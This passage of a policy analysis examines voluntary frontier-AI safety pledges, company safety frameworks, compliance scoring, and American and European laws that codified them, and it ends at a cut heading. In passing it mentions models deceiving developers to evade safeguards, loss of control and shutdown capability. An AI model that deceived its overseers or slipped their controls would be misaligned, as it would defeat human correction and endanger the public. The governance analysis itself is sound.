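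These grades do not measure compliance with the Seoul text, which asks for much less than the safety rules of an established industry, so a company could score 20 per cent and still have kept its word. But two of the weaknesses that SaferAI found in nearly all the frameworks concern what the companies promised in Seoul. The companies rarely put a number on the risk they would tolerate, and they rarely specified which capabilities would make them pause development. Unless those capabilities are specified, nobody can tell when the promise to stop should take effect.

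Some companies have also made their restraint conditional on what others do. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as it announces the change. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped an earlier promise to stop training a model if adequate safeguards were not ready. It argued that pausing alone would leave the field to less careful developers.

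That argument is reasonable, and it fits the stag hunt, where restraint benefits a company only if its rival also shows restraint. But the Seoul text contains no exception for a company whose competitors are racing. The companies made these changes openly, so outsiders could at least object. Still, rivals get little reassurance from a promise that a company can revise whenever keeping it becomes a burden.

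### Whether companies follow their frameworks

A company that publishes a framework may not follow it, and following it may not lower risk. Anyone can check online whether a framework has been published. Checking whether the company followed it requires knowing what tests the company ran, what the results were and what managers did about them. Checking whether the framework lowered risk requires a comparison with what would have happened without it.

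The clearest case of a company following its framework is Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons. Its framework required stricter protection in that case, so the company tightened security around the model and added filters to block dangerous requests, even though such filters also block some harmless ones. But Anthropic had adopted its framework in September 2023, before the Bletchley and Seoul summits, so this case is poor evidence for the value of signing a summit pledge.

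In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments. Google had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March but did not publish a full report on its safety tests until weeks later. Google told *Time* that it was fulfilling its commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's AI safety institute, had examined the model. It had earlier described the March version as experimental.

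Both sides had a reasonable argument, because the Seoul text is too vague to settle the matter. The companies promised "public transparency" about how they carried out the commitments, but set no deadline for reporting on a particular model. They also promised to explain how outsiders take part in their risk assessments, "if at all", so a company could comply by saying that none do.

A second dispute was about whether OpenAI had followed its own framework. In February 2026 OpenAI rated its GPT-5.3-Codex model as having "high" capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, argued that under the framework this rating required safeguards against the model itself acting against its developers' intentions, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only for a model that could also act on its own for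 long periods, and that the framework's wording had been ambiguous. It said it was confident it had complied with the law.

It is hard to say who was right without OpenAI's internal assessments. Publication helped by giving a critic a written rule to compare the model with. The main weakness of the arrangement is that OpenAI both wrote the rule and decided what it meant.

The attack on Hugging Face is stronger evidence of a failure in practice. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the attack. According to emails seen by the newspaper, executives had called for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. OpenAI's safety framework was more than two years old by then, but it evidently did not stop managers from rushing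 the tests.

A single accident cannot show that the frameworks never reduce risk, because nobody sees the accidents they prevent. To estimate their effect, a researcher would need to compare records of close calls from companies with and without frameworks, adjusting for how powerful each company's models are. Companies do not publish such records in comparable form.

### Whether signing made a difference

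Companies began publishing frameworks in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic was first, and OpenAI followed in December. Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the summit opened. The pledge cannot have caused the first two, and it is unclear whether Google DeepMind published sooner because the summit was approaching.

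The other nine are better evidence that the summits had an effect. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published between 3 and 10 February 2025, and the Paris summit opened on the 10th, so the deadline almost certainly affected when they published.

The pledge may also have affected whether companies published at all. Meta had signed no earlier promise to write such a document, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was then a strong advocate of releasing models openly, which is hard to reconcile with setting a threshold for withholding one. xAI's draft was unfinished, which suggests the company would not have published it without a deadline. However, companies were also under pressure to publish from customers, staff and expected legislation.

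Comparing the signatories with companies that did not sign helps only a little. The Chinese developer DeepSeek never signed and had published nothing comparable by March 2025, but neither had the three Chinese companies that did sign. The American developers that signed were mostly those already worried about severe risk or about their reputation with governments, so they differed from the non-signatories from the start, just as the countries invited to Bletchley differed from those left out.

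The Seoul summit probably spread an existing practice from about three companies to about 12 faster than the companies would have done on their own. That is an achievement for two days of talks. The summit probably had much less effect on how the companies work internally, because they could meet the deadline with a document.

### The White House commitments of 2023

Researchers have studied an earlier set of voluntary promises more systematically. In July 2023, seven companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House, on subjects ranging from safety tests to watermarks for AI-generated images. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked how well all 16 had kept the commitments by the end of 2024.

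Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the White House's wording. For example, the commitment on research into risks to society became four questions, including whether the company advances AI safety research and whether it takes steps to protect children. A company got a point for each question if it had published enough evidence of doing what the question described. They ignored leaks and press reports, so each company's score depended on what it had chosen to disclose.

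The companies' average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, equivalent to 25 of the 30 questions, and Apple scored lowest with 13 per cent. The six highest scorers were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body. On six of the eight commitments, at least one company got full marks.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The average score was 17 per cent, and 11 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. The other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) earned about eight of the 15 points available.

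A company that scored zero on this item may still have protected its weights. Publicly describing a security system can help thieves, and the companies had promised public reports on only one of the eight commitments. Some signatories, such as Salesforce and Adobe, do not mainly build large models, so the promise was a poor fit for them. Apple also had only five months to act.

The scores may also be too high, because some questions were easy for any large company to satisfy and companies got credit for things they would have done anyway. The 53 per cent is best read as the share of the promises that companies could be seen to have kept, not as an estimate of how much the White House changed their behaviour.

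Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, six months after making a pledge, what they have done about each part of it and whether they would have done it anyway. The Seoul text was an improvement in one respect, because it specified a document and a date for delivering it. But it also assigned no one to check the results, and METR and SaferAI did so on their own initiative.

### The pledges that came after Seoul

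Companies could have learned from these experiences and made more precise pledges in New Delhi, but the ones they made there were less precise. The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments cover only usage statistics and tests in more languages. Both are useful, and outsiders can check whether the statistics are published. However, Anthropic and OpenAI were already publishing studies of how people used their models, so for them the first promise largely described what they already did. Neither promise would require a company to hold back a dangerous model.

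Companies made their more ambitious pledges in late 2026 outside the summit series. On 29 September, Donald Trump and the heads or founders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House, as did OpenAI's president. The companies promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and stop them from hacking other systems. They also promised to hire an independent external auditor and have a board committee review the findings.

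Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball noted that the White House had announced no way to enforce it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, noted that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps in some form or had promised them before. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objected that the accord let the companies define the scope of their own oversight.

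Wheeler's objection applies particularly to the auditors. Financial auditors check a company's accounts against rules the company did not write. Frontier AI has no equivalent rules, so an auditor may be able to confirm only that a company follows its own controls. That would still improve on the Seoul arrangement, which does not require anyone outside the company to confirm this.

The accord has become more precise since it was signed. On 3 December, the White House published deadlines agreed with the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them in full. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a first review by the board committee. None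 of the deadlines requires an auditor to finish its work, so a company could meet them all before anyone had examined a model.

Emmanuel Macron hosted another group of governments and companies on 9 November. Six states and ten companies initially signed their declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. By 20 November, the signatories were 17 states and ten developers. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The United States, China, Google and Meta were not on the original list, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

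The Paris Call goes further than the Seoul commitments in some ways. Developers promise to be able to shut down a model under their control, including during training and internal use, which is where the Hugging Face attack began. Signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, which would let outsiders compare models. The text published by the Élysée lists the Seoul commitments among the earlier efforts it builds on. So the Seoul pledges still had a place in diplomacy, even though the summits in Paris and New Delhi had done little with them.

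CeSIA, a French AI safety group that campaigns for international red lines, criticised the Paris Call as too weak. The text supports that criticism, since it sets no shared risk limits, as Stanciuc notes, and no deadline. In the version published by the Government of the Netherlands, developers agree to support independent evaluation only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which commits them to little beyond what they already do. They also commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this will matter only where such standards exist.

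Mistral's signature also shows that breaking an old pledge may do little to keep a company from signing a new one. Mistral was among the companies that had missed the Seoul deadline, and there is no sign that the other signatories asked it to keep that promise first.

The least precise text of the year came from Buckingham Palace on 4 December. King Charles III had gathered AI executives in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a charity, helped turn the discussions into ten principles. Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic helped draft them. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) quotes the foundation as saying that the principles do not prescribe a regulatory system. One principle describes prudence at the frontier as common sense. Another, according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*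 (2026), is that AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design".

No company could be shown to have broken these principles, because they do not require any particular action. It would be unfair to call that a failure, since the organisers offered them as shared values and not as commitments, but they should not be counted as safety promises. They might still help a norm develop, as the Bletchley declaration did, by giving employees and politicians respectable words to quote.

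| Pledge | What an outsider can check | When must a company hold back a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul, May 2024 | Whether a framework appeared by 10 February 2025 | When risk exceeds a threshold the company sets |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Whether usage statistics and language tests appear | Not covered |
| White House, September 2026 | Whether a team, an auditor and a timetable exist by 31 December | No shared rule |
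| Paris Call, November 2026 | Whether evaluation results appear in a standard format | No shared limit, but it must be able to shut a model down |
| Buckingham Palace, December 2026 | Nothing specific | Not covered |

OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies that signed the Seoul commitments, the White House accord and the Paris Call. Google and Meta signed the first two but not the third, at least initially. When several pledges are available, a company may sign only the ones that suit it, and each new pledge makes the earlier ones harder to track.

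### What a normal compliance rate looks like

The G7's record is a rough benchmark for AI summits, because the leaders of these seven rich democracies also meet every year and make promises that no court can enforce. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto selects some of each summit's promises and checks what members did about them before the next summit. It gives a member +1 for fully or almost fully keeping a promise, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or the opposite of what it promised.

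The group then averages the scores and converts the average into a percentage by adding 1 and dividing by 2, so an average of 0.5 becomes 75 per cent. Results in recent decades have typically been around that level or higher, which looks like strong evidence that leaders keep unenforceable promises.

However, the percentage is easy to misread. Suppose the seven members and the EU have all made the same promise. The result is 75 per cent if four of the eight keep it fully and four partially, but also if six keep it fully and two ignore it. If all eight start work and none finishes, the result is 50 per cent, although nobody has kept the promise.

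Easy promises are a bigger problem. Many G7 commitments are to "continue" or "support" something that governments already do. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that compliance with international agreements is often high because the agreements require little that states wouldn't do anyway. They were answering scholars who had concluded that enforcement mattered little because states usually keep their agreements without much of it.

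Downs, Rocke and Barsoom proposed judging an agreement by its depth, meaning how much it changes what states would otherwise have done. An agreement with no depth gets perfect compliance because it requires only what states would have done anyway. Deeper agreements require states to give up more, which increases what a state gains by cheating, so they need stronger penalties to keep states complying.

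Compliance rates can mislead. Suppose a company already tests each model for four weeks before release. If it promises to test for at least four weeks, it will keep its promise every time, and its models will be no safer. If it promises eight weeks and manages six, it will break its promise, but each model will get two extra weeks of testing. A tracker that counts only kept promises would score the first pledge higher, although the second did more good.

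An easy promise may still prove useful later. It can become more demanding if the situation changes, as a pledge to hold back dangerous models did once the models became dangerous, and it can give outsiders a text to quote. But a high compliance rate is not evidence that either has happened.

Applying the G7 method to the Seoul deadline gives 12 companies +1, IBM and Samsung 0 and the remaining six −1. The average is 0.3, which converts to 65 per cent. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed, so they had little left to do to meet the deadline. Leaving them out lowers the result to 59 per cent. These figures are somewhat below the G7's usual scores, but most companies had to do something new to meet the Seoul deadline.

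Neither figure covers the promise not to build a model whose risks are intolerable, which is by far the most demanding of the Seoul commitments. The closest thing to a test came on 28 September 2026, when OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. The next day, Sam Altman said that OpenAI was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model". In the remarks that Rugaber and colleagues quote, Altman said this was because OpenAI needed convincing evidence of safety, and he did not mention a threshold or the Seoul pledge. OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to be careful two months after the attack on Hugging Face, so its restraint does not show that the pledge was working.

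## How voluntary pledges can become law

The safety framework is the clearest case of a voluntary promise on frontier risk becoming a legal duty. In September 2023, only Anthropic had published one. Three years later, California required the largest developers to have one, and the EU did too in practice. New York and Illinois had passed laws that will require one. The summits helped spread the practice that legislators copied, but there is little sign that the summits caused them to act.

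A pledge becomes law most easily after it has become common practice. A few companies write down what they do, others copy them, and legislators then require every company to do the same. By then, nobody can plausibly argue that the practice is impossible. Companies that already comply may support the law because it imposes the same costs on their competitors.

### The European code

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The European Parliament added rules for general-purpose models in 2023, and negotiators agreed on the final law that December. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". It presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations.

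The EU took up the safety framework through its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. A company that signs the code's safety chapter promises to write a framework, decide in advance how much risk it will accept, and not go ahead with a model that exceeds that level. This is close to the most demanding promise from Seoul. The company still chooses the level, but it must send its framework to the Commission's AI Office, which can question the reasoning.

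Companies can refuse to sign the code, as Meta did, but the Act still applies to them. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies, while a company that refuses has to show it by other means. The duties began on 2 August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to fine companies for breaking them.

### Three American states

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies in full to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must write, implement, comply with and publish a framework on ten subjects, including risk thresholds, outside assessment, protection of model weights and the risks of using a model inside the company. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the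 new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

The most important words in California's law are "comply with", because they make it illegal for a company to ignore its own framework. After Seoul, a company that did so was only breaking a promise. The dispute over whether OpenAI followed its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex would once have affected only the company's reputation, but since January 2026 the state's attorney general has been able to take such disputes to court.

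New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York also set up an office that can write further rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains.

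Illinois followed in July 2026 with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which lists the same ten subjects but adds an annual independent audit. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

| Law | Main duties | When they apply | Maximum fine |
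|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Assess and reduce systemic risks; code signatories also write a framework | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
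| Illinois, SB 315 | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents within 72 hours; pay for an annual audit | January 2027, but January 2028 for the framework and audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The American fines are tiny for the companies concerned. A developer with revenue of $20 billion could owe California $1 million for a violation, or 0.005 per cent of that revenue. The EU could fine the same developer $600 million. The state laws therefore depend more on publicity, and on companies' reluctance to be caught breaking the law, than on the fines.

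### What the summits contributed

Campaigners and legislators in California were working on frontier AI policy before the first summit. State senator Scott Wiener published an outline bill in September 2023, seven weeks before Bletchley. In February 2024, three months before Seoul, he introduced SB 1047, which would have required safety tests, outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. When OpenAI opposed the bill that August, Wiener replied that the bill would only require large developers to do what they had already committed to do.

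Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice. After they reported in June 2025, Wiener's office changed SB 53 to match their recommendations more closely, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists SB 1047, the EU's AI Act and the experts' report as the bill's inspirations, but does not list any summit. Three advocacy groups officially sponsored the bill, so the campaign was largely domestic.

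In the findings at the start of SB 53, the legislators credited the major developers with having "already voluntarily established" frameworks "as an industry best practice", and did not mention a summit either. Anthropic likewise told the committee in its letter of support that the bill would formalise what Anthropic and many other developers already did. This supports the view that the template for the law came from companies rather than summits.

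But the Seoul summit helped make that practice common, since nine of the 12 companies with a framework by March 2025 published theirs after the summit. The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, argued in a letter that the duty to publish was "in line with voluntary commitments that companies have already made" (reproduced in Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *SB 53*, 2025). The letter does not name the commitments, and the companies had also made similar ones to the Biden White House.

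The summits also had a considerable influence on how California's legislators understood the problem, through Bengio's scientific report, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley. The Assembly committee relied on the report for much of its account of the risks and quoted its "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may choose the wrong measures, while those that wait for proof may act too late. By the time the committee cited the report, however, Wiener had been trying to pass a law for nearly two years.

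The link is more direct in Europe. One of the AI Act's recitals, the passages that explain a law's purpose, attributes concern about "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" to "international approaches". The Bletchley declaration, issued five weeks before negotiators agreed on the Act, uses the same words about control. The Act also directed the code's drafters to take international approaches into account. Bengio chaired one of the drafting groups, and a memo by Velasco and colleagues defending the summits credits the drafters with building on the summits' results.

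Even so, the Commission had proposed the Act more than two years before Bletchley, and Parliament had voted for rules on general-purpose models five months before it. The summit therefore cannot explain why the EU decided to regulate AI, but it probably influenced which risks the EU named and what the EU asked companies to document under its code.

Attending or hosting a summit has not reliably led to legislation. Britain hosted the first one but still had no law on the development of frontier AI by July 2025 (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, *From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025). South Korea passed an AI law with duties for developers of very large models seven months after the Seoul summit, but its legislators had been discussing AI bills for years. The US federal government signed three of the four summit declarations but has no equivalent law, and the three states that have one were not parties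 to any declaration.

### No federal duty in the United States

Most frontier developers are American, so the gap in federal law is important. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report safety test results for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. California, New York and Illinois all kept the 10^26 figure. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) had already described that threshold as an emerging standard for extra scrutiny.

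Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026 (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). In June, House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a bill that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require safety frameworks, independent audits and incident reports under a single national standard (Shumaker, *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*).

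In September, senators were discussing a stronger bill. The draft would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would also override state AI laws. As of 5 December, Congress does not appear to have passed any of these proposals.

For now, three states' laws fill much of the gap. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls them "essentially a national framework". Legislators estimate that the three states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market, Dougherty (2026) reported. A framework that a company publishes for California is also available to everyone else. The arrangement is fragile because Congress could override the states. Illinois passed its law despite the Trump administration's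 strong opposition to state AI laws, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

### From voluntary consent to the Rotterdam Convention

Governments have previously turned a voluntary procedure for trade in hazardous chemicals into international law. In the 1980s, companies in rich countries exported pesticides that their own governments had banned or severely restricted. Many importing countries had little capacity to check shipments or protect farm workers.

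In 1989 two UN bodies, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the UN Environment Programme, introduced a voluntary procedure called prior informed consent. They sent governments information about each listed chemical, and each government replied whether it would accept imports. Exporting countries were supposed to ensure their companies respected the answer, but they had no legal duty to. In September 1998 governments adopted the Rotterdam Convention, which made the procedure binding on the countries that joined. It came into force in February 2004, after 50 countries had ratified it.

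Importing countries had pushed for a treaty because exporters could ignore a refusal under the voluntary procedure. At the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, governments set a target of full participation in the procedure by 2000, possibly through a binding agreement. The Rio text was non-binding, but the summit helped start negotiations on a treaty.

The years of voluntary practice also made the treaty easier to write. Governments had already appointed officials to answer the notices, and the two UN bodies had a working list of chemicals. Formal negotiations took only two years, from March 1996 to March 1998. The European Community had made the procedure compulsory for its own exporters in 1992, so European companies had reason to want the same rules for competitors elsewhere. Exporters also had to do fairly little under the treaty, because it did not ban any chemical.

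Some of these conditions hold for AI. The EU and California have again been the first to make a voluntary practice compulsory, and companies that must comply there have a reason to want the same rules for their rivals. The countries behind the Norway–Finland call resemble the importers of the 1980s because most of them will use frontier models that others build. The common framework that António Guterres wants within a year would be voluntary, so it would put AI roughly where chemicals were in 1989.

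The biggest difference is that the chemicals procedure had a list of specific chemicals. A customs officer can look up a pesticide by name, and its toxicity does not change from month to month. Governments have no agreed list of dangerous AI capabilities and no shared threshold for any of them, and a new model can make last year's tests obsolete. Without that agreement, a treaty could still require every developer to publish a framework, but it could not specify when a model is too dangerous to release.

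Another problem is that governments took nine years to adopt the treaty after the voluntary procedure began, and it took another five and a half to come into force. If AI followed the same timetable from the Seoul summit, governments would adopt a treaty in 2033 and it would bind them around the end of 2038. That is far too slow if the forecasts that Altman and Hassabis gave in New Delhi are even roughly right.

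The Rotterdam Convention also shows that the country that matters most may not join a binding treaty. The United States, a major chemicals exporter, signed the convention in 1998 but has never ratified it. The countries that did join must agree unanimously to add a chemical to the convention's list, so since 2006 a few of them have been able to repeatedly block the listing of chrysotile asbestos, which causes cancer.

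### Whether the laws fix a low standard

A law that copies what companies already do may do little except make a weak practice permanent. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California does not require a developer to reduce a risk that it finds. The developer has to describe its approach to risk reduction in a framework and then follow it, so one that promises little has little to do. The Assembly committee acknowledged that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these frameworks, so one that SaferAI would grade at 20 per cent could be legal.

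The bills became weaker on the way to becoming law. California's SB 1047 and the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed would both have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk. That rule would have given legal force to the promise made in Seoul to hold back dangerous models, but neither state's final law contains it. California's legislators also cut the maximum fine in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

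They also narrowed the incidents that companies must report, mostly to those that cause actual harm. Losing control of a model now counts only if someone dies or is injured. A company must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around safeguards, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. It is therefore debatable whether OpenAI would have had to report the attack on Hugging Face, even though a reporting system should cover warnings of that kind.

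Even a low standard can improve the conduct of companies that were below it. Lawfare notes that SB 53 formalises what a few developers, such as Anthropic, already did, but also compels disclosure from those that had not followed best practice, such as xAI. California business groups complained, however, that the law's $500 million revenue threshold could exempt a small company with a dangerous model, and cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example of what small companies can build.

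Anthropic also argued that without a law, developers might cut back their safety programmes to compete. SB 53 still allows a company to weaken its safety framework, but requires it to publish the change and a justification. Anthropic weakened its own framework a month after the law took effect.

Legislators can raise a low standard once it exists, which is the best reply to the objection. DLA Piper (2026) found that where the California and New York laws differed, Illinois generally chose the stronger version. Illinois also restored the independent audits that California had dropped, starting two years earlier than California had planned. But an existing standard can also lead a state to weaken its own proposal. New York's first version had fines of up to $10 million, and $30 million for repeat offences, before the state moved closer to California's law.

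Whether the standard rises depends partly on whether states remain free to experiment. A national law with audits like those in Illinois would raise the standard in California and New York. If Congress instead suspended the state laws without replacing them, American developers would still have to follow the EU's rules, but at home they would return to the arrangement made in Seoul, in which each company follows its framework only as long as it chooses.

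## How knowledge is kept or lost between summits

Unlike a law, which stays in force after the politicians who passed it leave office, a summit promise lasts only as long as somebody remembers it and has a reason to bring it up. The institutes and scientific report that came out of the AI summits preserve technical knowledge fairly well, but nobody is responsible for preserving political promises. One of the most ambitious promises governments made in Seoul disappeared within nine months.

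### What carries memory from one summit to the next

Much of the knowledge from a summit is in people's heads. A leader's "sherpa", the official who negotiates a summit text on the leader's behalf, knows which phrase took three days to agree and which delegation nearly refused to sign. That knowledge is lost when the sherpa changes jobs. Written records last longer, but a list of promises is useful only if each one has an owner, a deadline and somebody checking it. A standing body keeps staff and records together between meetings. A shared scientific report lets officials who have never met start from the same account of the risks.

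The G7's administrative team changes with each presidency, and officials rely on informal contacts. Velasco and colleagues warn that this can lead to irregular records and lost knowledge. But the G7 has the same seven members every year, so each government can keep its own files on what the others promised. The AI summits can't rely on that, because at least 62 of the 90 countries that endorsed the New Delhi declaration had no seat of their own at Bletchley.

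### The safety institutes and their network

Britain's AI Safety Institute grew out of a government taskforce with an initial £100 million. The United States announced its own institute during the Bletchley summit, and Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada and France had set up similar bodies by the Paris summit. Leaders in Seoul agreed to link the institutes, which launched an international network in San Francisco six months later, in November 2024. China is not among the ten founding members that Dennis, Clifford and colleagues list in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

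The network's main work has been to run the same tests in several countries and compare the results. In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and learned that small differences in how they set up a test could change the score. In the second, which covered ten languages from Farsi to Telugu, safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. A third exercise tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity risks. Separately, the American and British institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release in late 2024.

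Any agreement on frontier risk would depend on different institutes getting comparable results when they test the same model. Suppose two governments agree that a company must hold back any model that scores above 60 on a test of biological weapons knowledge. If one institute gets 55 and the other gets 65 from the same model, the agreement doesn't settle whether the company can release it. The joint testing exercises have so far mostly covered easier subjects than weapons or loss of control, partly because governments are reluctant to share their most sensitive tests.

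The two leading institutes and the network no longer have "safety" in their names. In February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. The Trump administration turned the American one into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. In December the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator.

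The work an institute's staff do matters more than its new name. Britain's institute stopped working on bias and freedom of speech to concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, which brought it closer to frontier risk. In July 2025 it also launched a £15 million research programme on keeping AI systems under human control. The institute is a success if judged by whether knowledge survives a change of government, since a Conservative government founded it and Labour kept it after winning the July 2024 election.

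The American record is more mixed and shows that a government can keep its experts and still make decisions without them. According to Reuters, the US delegation to Paris left out the institute's technical staff, and its first director had resigned by then. But the testing continued. Tanner and colleagues report that CAISI, which inherited agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024, announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. A month later, Trump signed an executive order that lets developers volunteer to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The order put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and gave CAISI's parent agency only a consultative role. Tanner and colleagues could not tell whether CAISI's tests would form part of the new arrangement or run alongside it.

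### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the Bletchley summit, and Yoshua Bengio chairs it. About 100 researchers contribute. Some 30 countries, together with the EU, the OECD and the UN, each nominate someone to an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide what goes in. For the IPCC's main climate reports, by contrast, governments approve the summary line by line. The AI report is much quicker to write as a result, but governments can disown its findings more easily.

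The International AI Safety Report appeared in an interim version just before the Seoul summit, in full in January 2025, and in a second edition in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. Two short updates followed the first full report in late 2025, because a yearly report had trouble keeping up with the technology. Each summit so far has therefore had a recent account of the evidence, whatever the host wanted to talk about. The staff who organise the report work in Britain's AI Security Institute, so two of the summits' main products depend on one government's budget.

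The United States backed the first full report but declined to back the second. China and about 30 other governments and organisations continued their support. No government has a veto, so the American withdrawal neither stopped publication nor softened the text. But the country where most frontier developers are based no longer formally supported the shared account of what their models can do.

There is some evidence that governments use the report. Experts convened by Tanner and colleagues in July 2026 noted that its three categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) now appear in Chinese AI law. This influence is striking because China did not sign the Seoul ministers' statement and is outside the institutes' network. But the experts spoke anonymously, and adopting the categories does not commit China to treating the risks as others do.

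The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does a similar job with a wider mandate. The General Assembly appointed the panel's members from all five UN regions, and Bengio chairs it jointly with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel peace laureate. Its first report, in July 2026, covered seven areas, including security, jobs, human rights and children's wellbeing. Shorter papers are to follow on the environment, child safety and how well existing governance works.

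| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Governments at Bletchley, 2023 | UN General Assembly, 2025 |
| Who writes it | About 100 researchers under Bengio | 40 members, with Bengio and Ressa as co-chairs |
| Main subject | General-purpose AI and its risks | AI and society as a whole |
| How long it will last | No fixed term; relies on continued support | Three-year remit |
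| Policy recommendations | None | None |

The panel can speak for more of the world, but the older report has had more time and space to examine frontier risk. They overlap enough that governments may eventually decide to pay for only one. Both also rely heavily on Bengio, which helps knowledge pass between them but makes them less independent than they might appear when their conclusions are similar.

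### What happened to the thresholds promise

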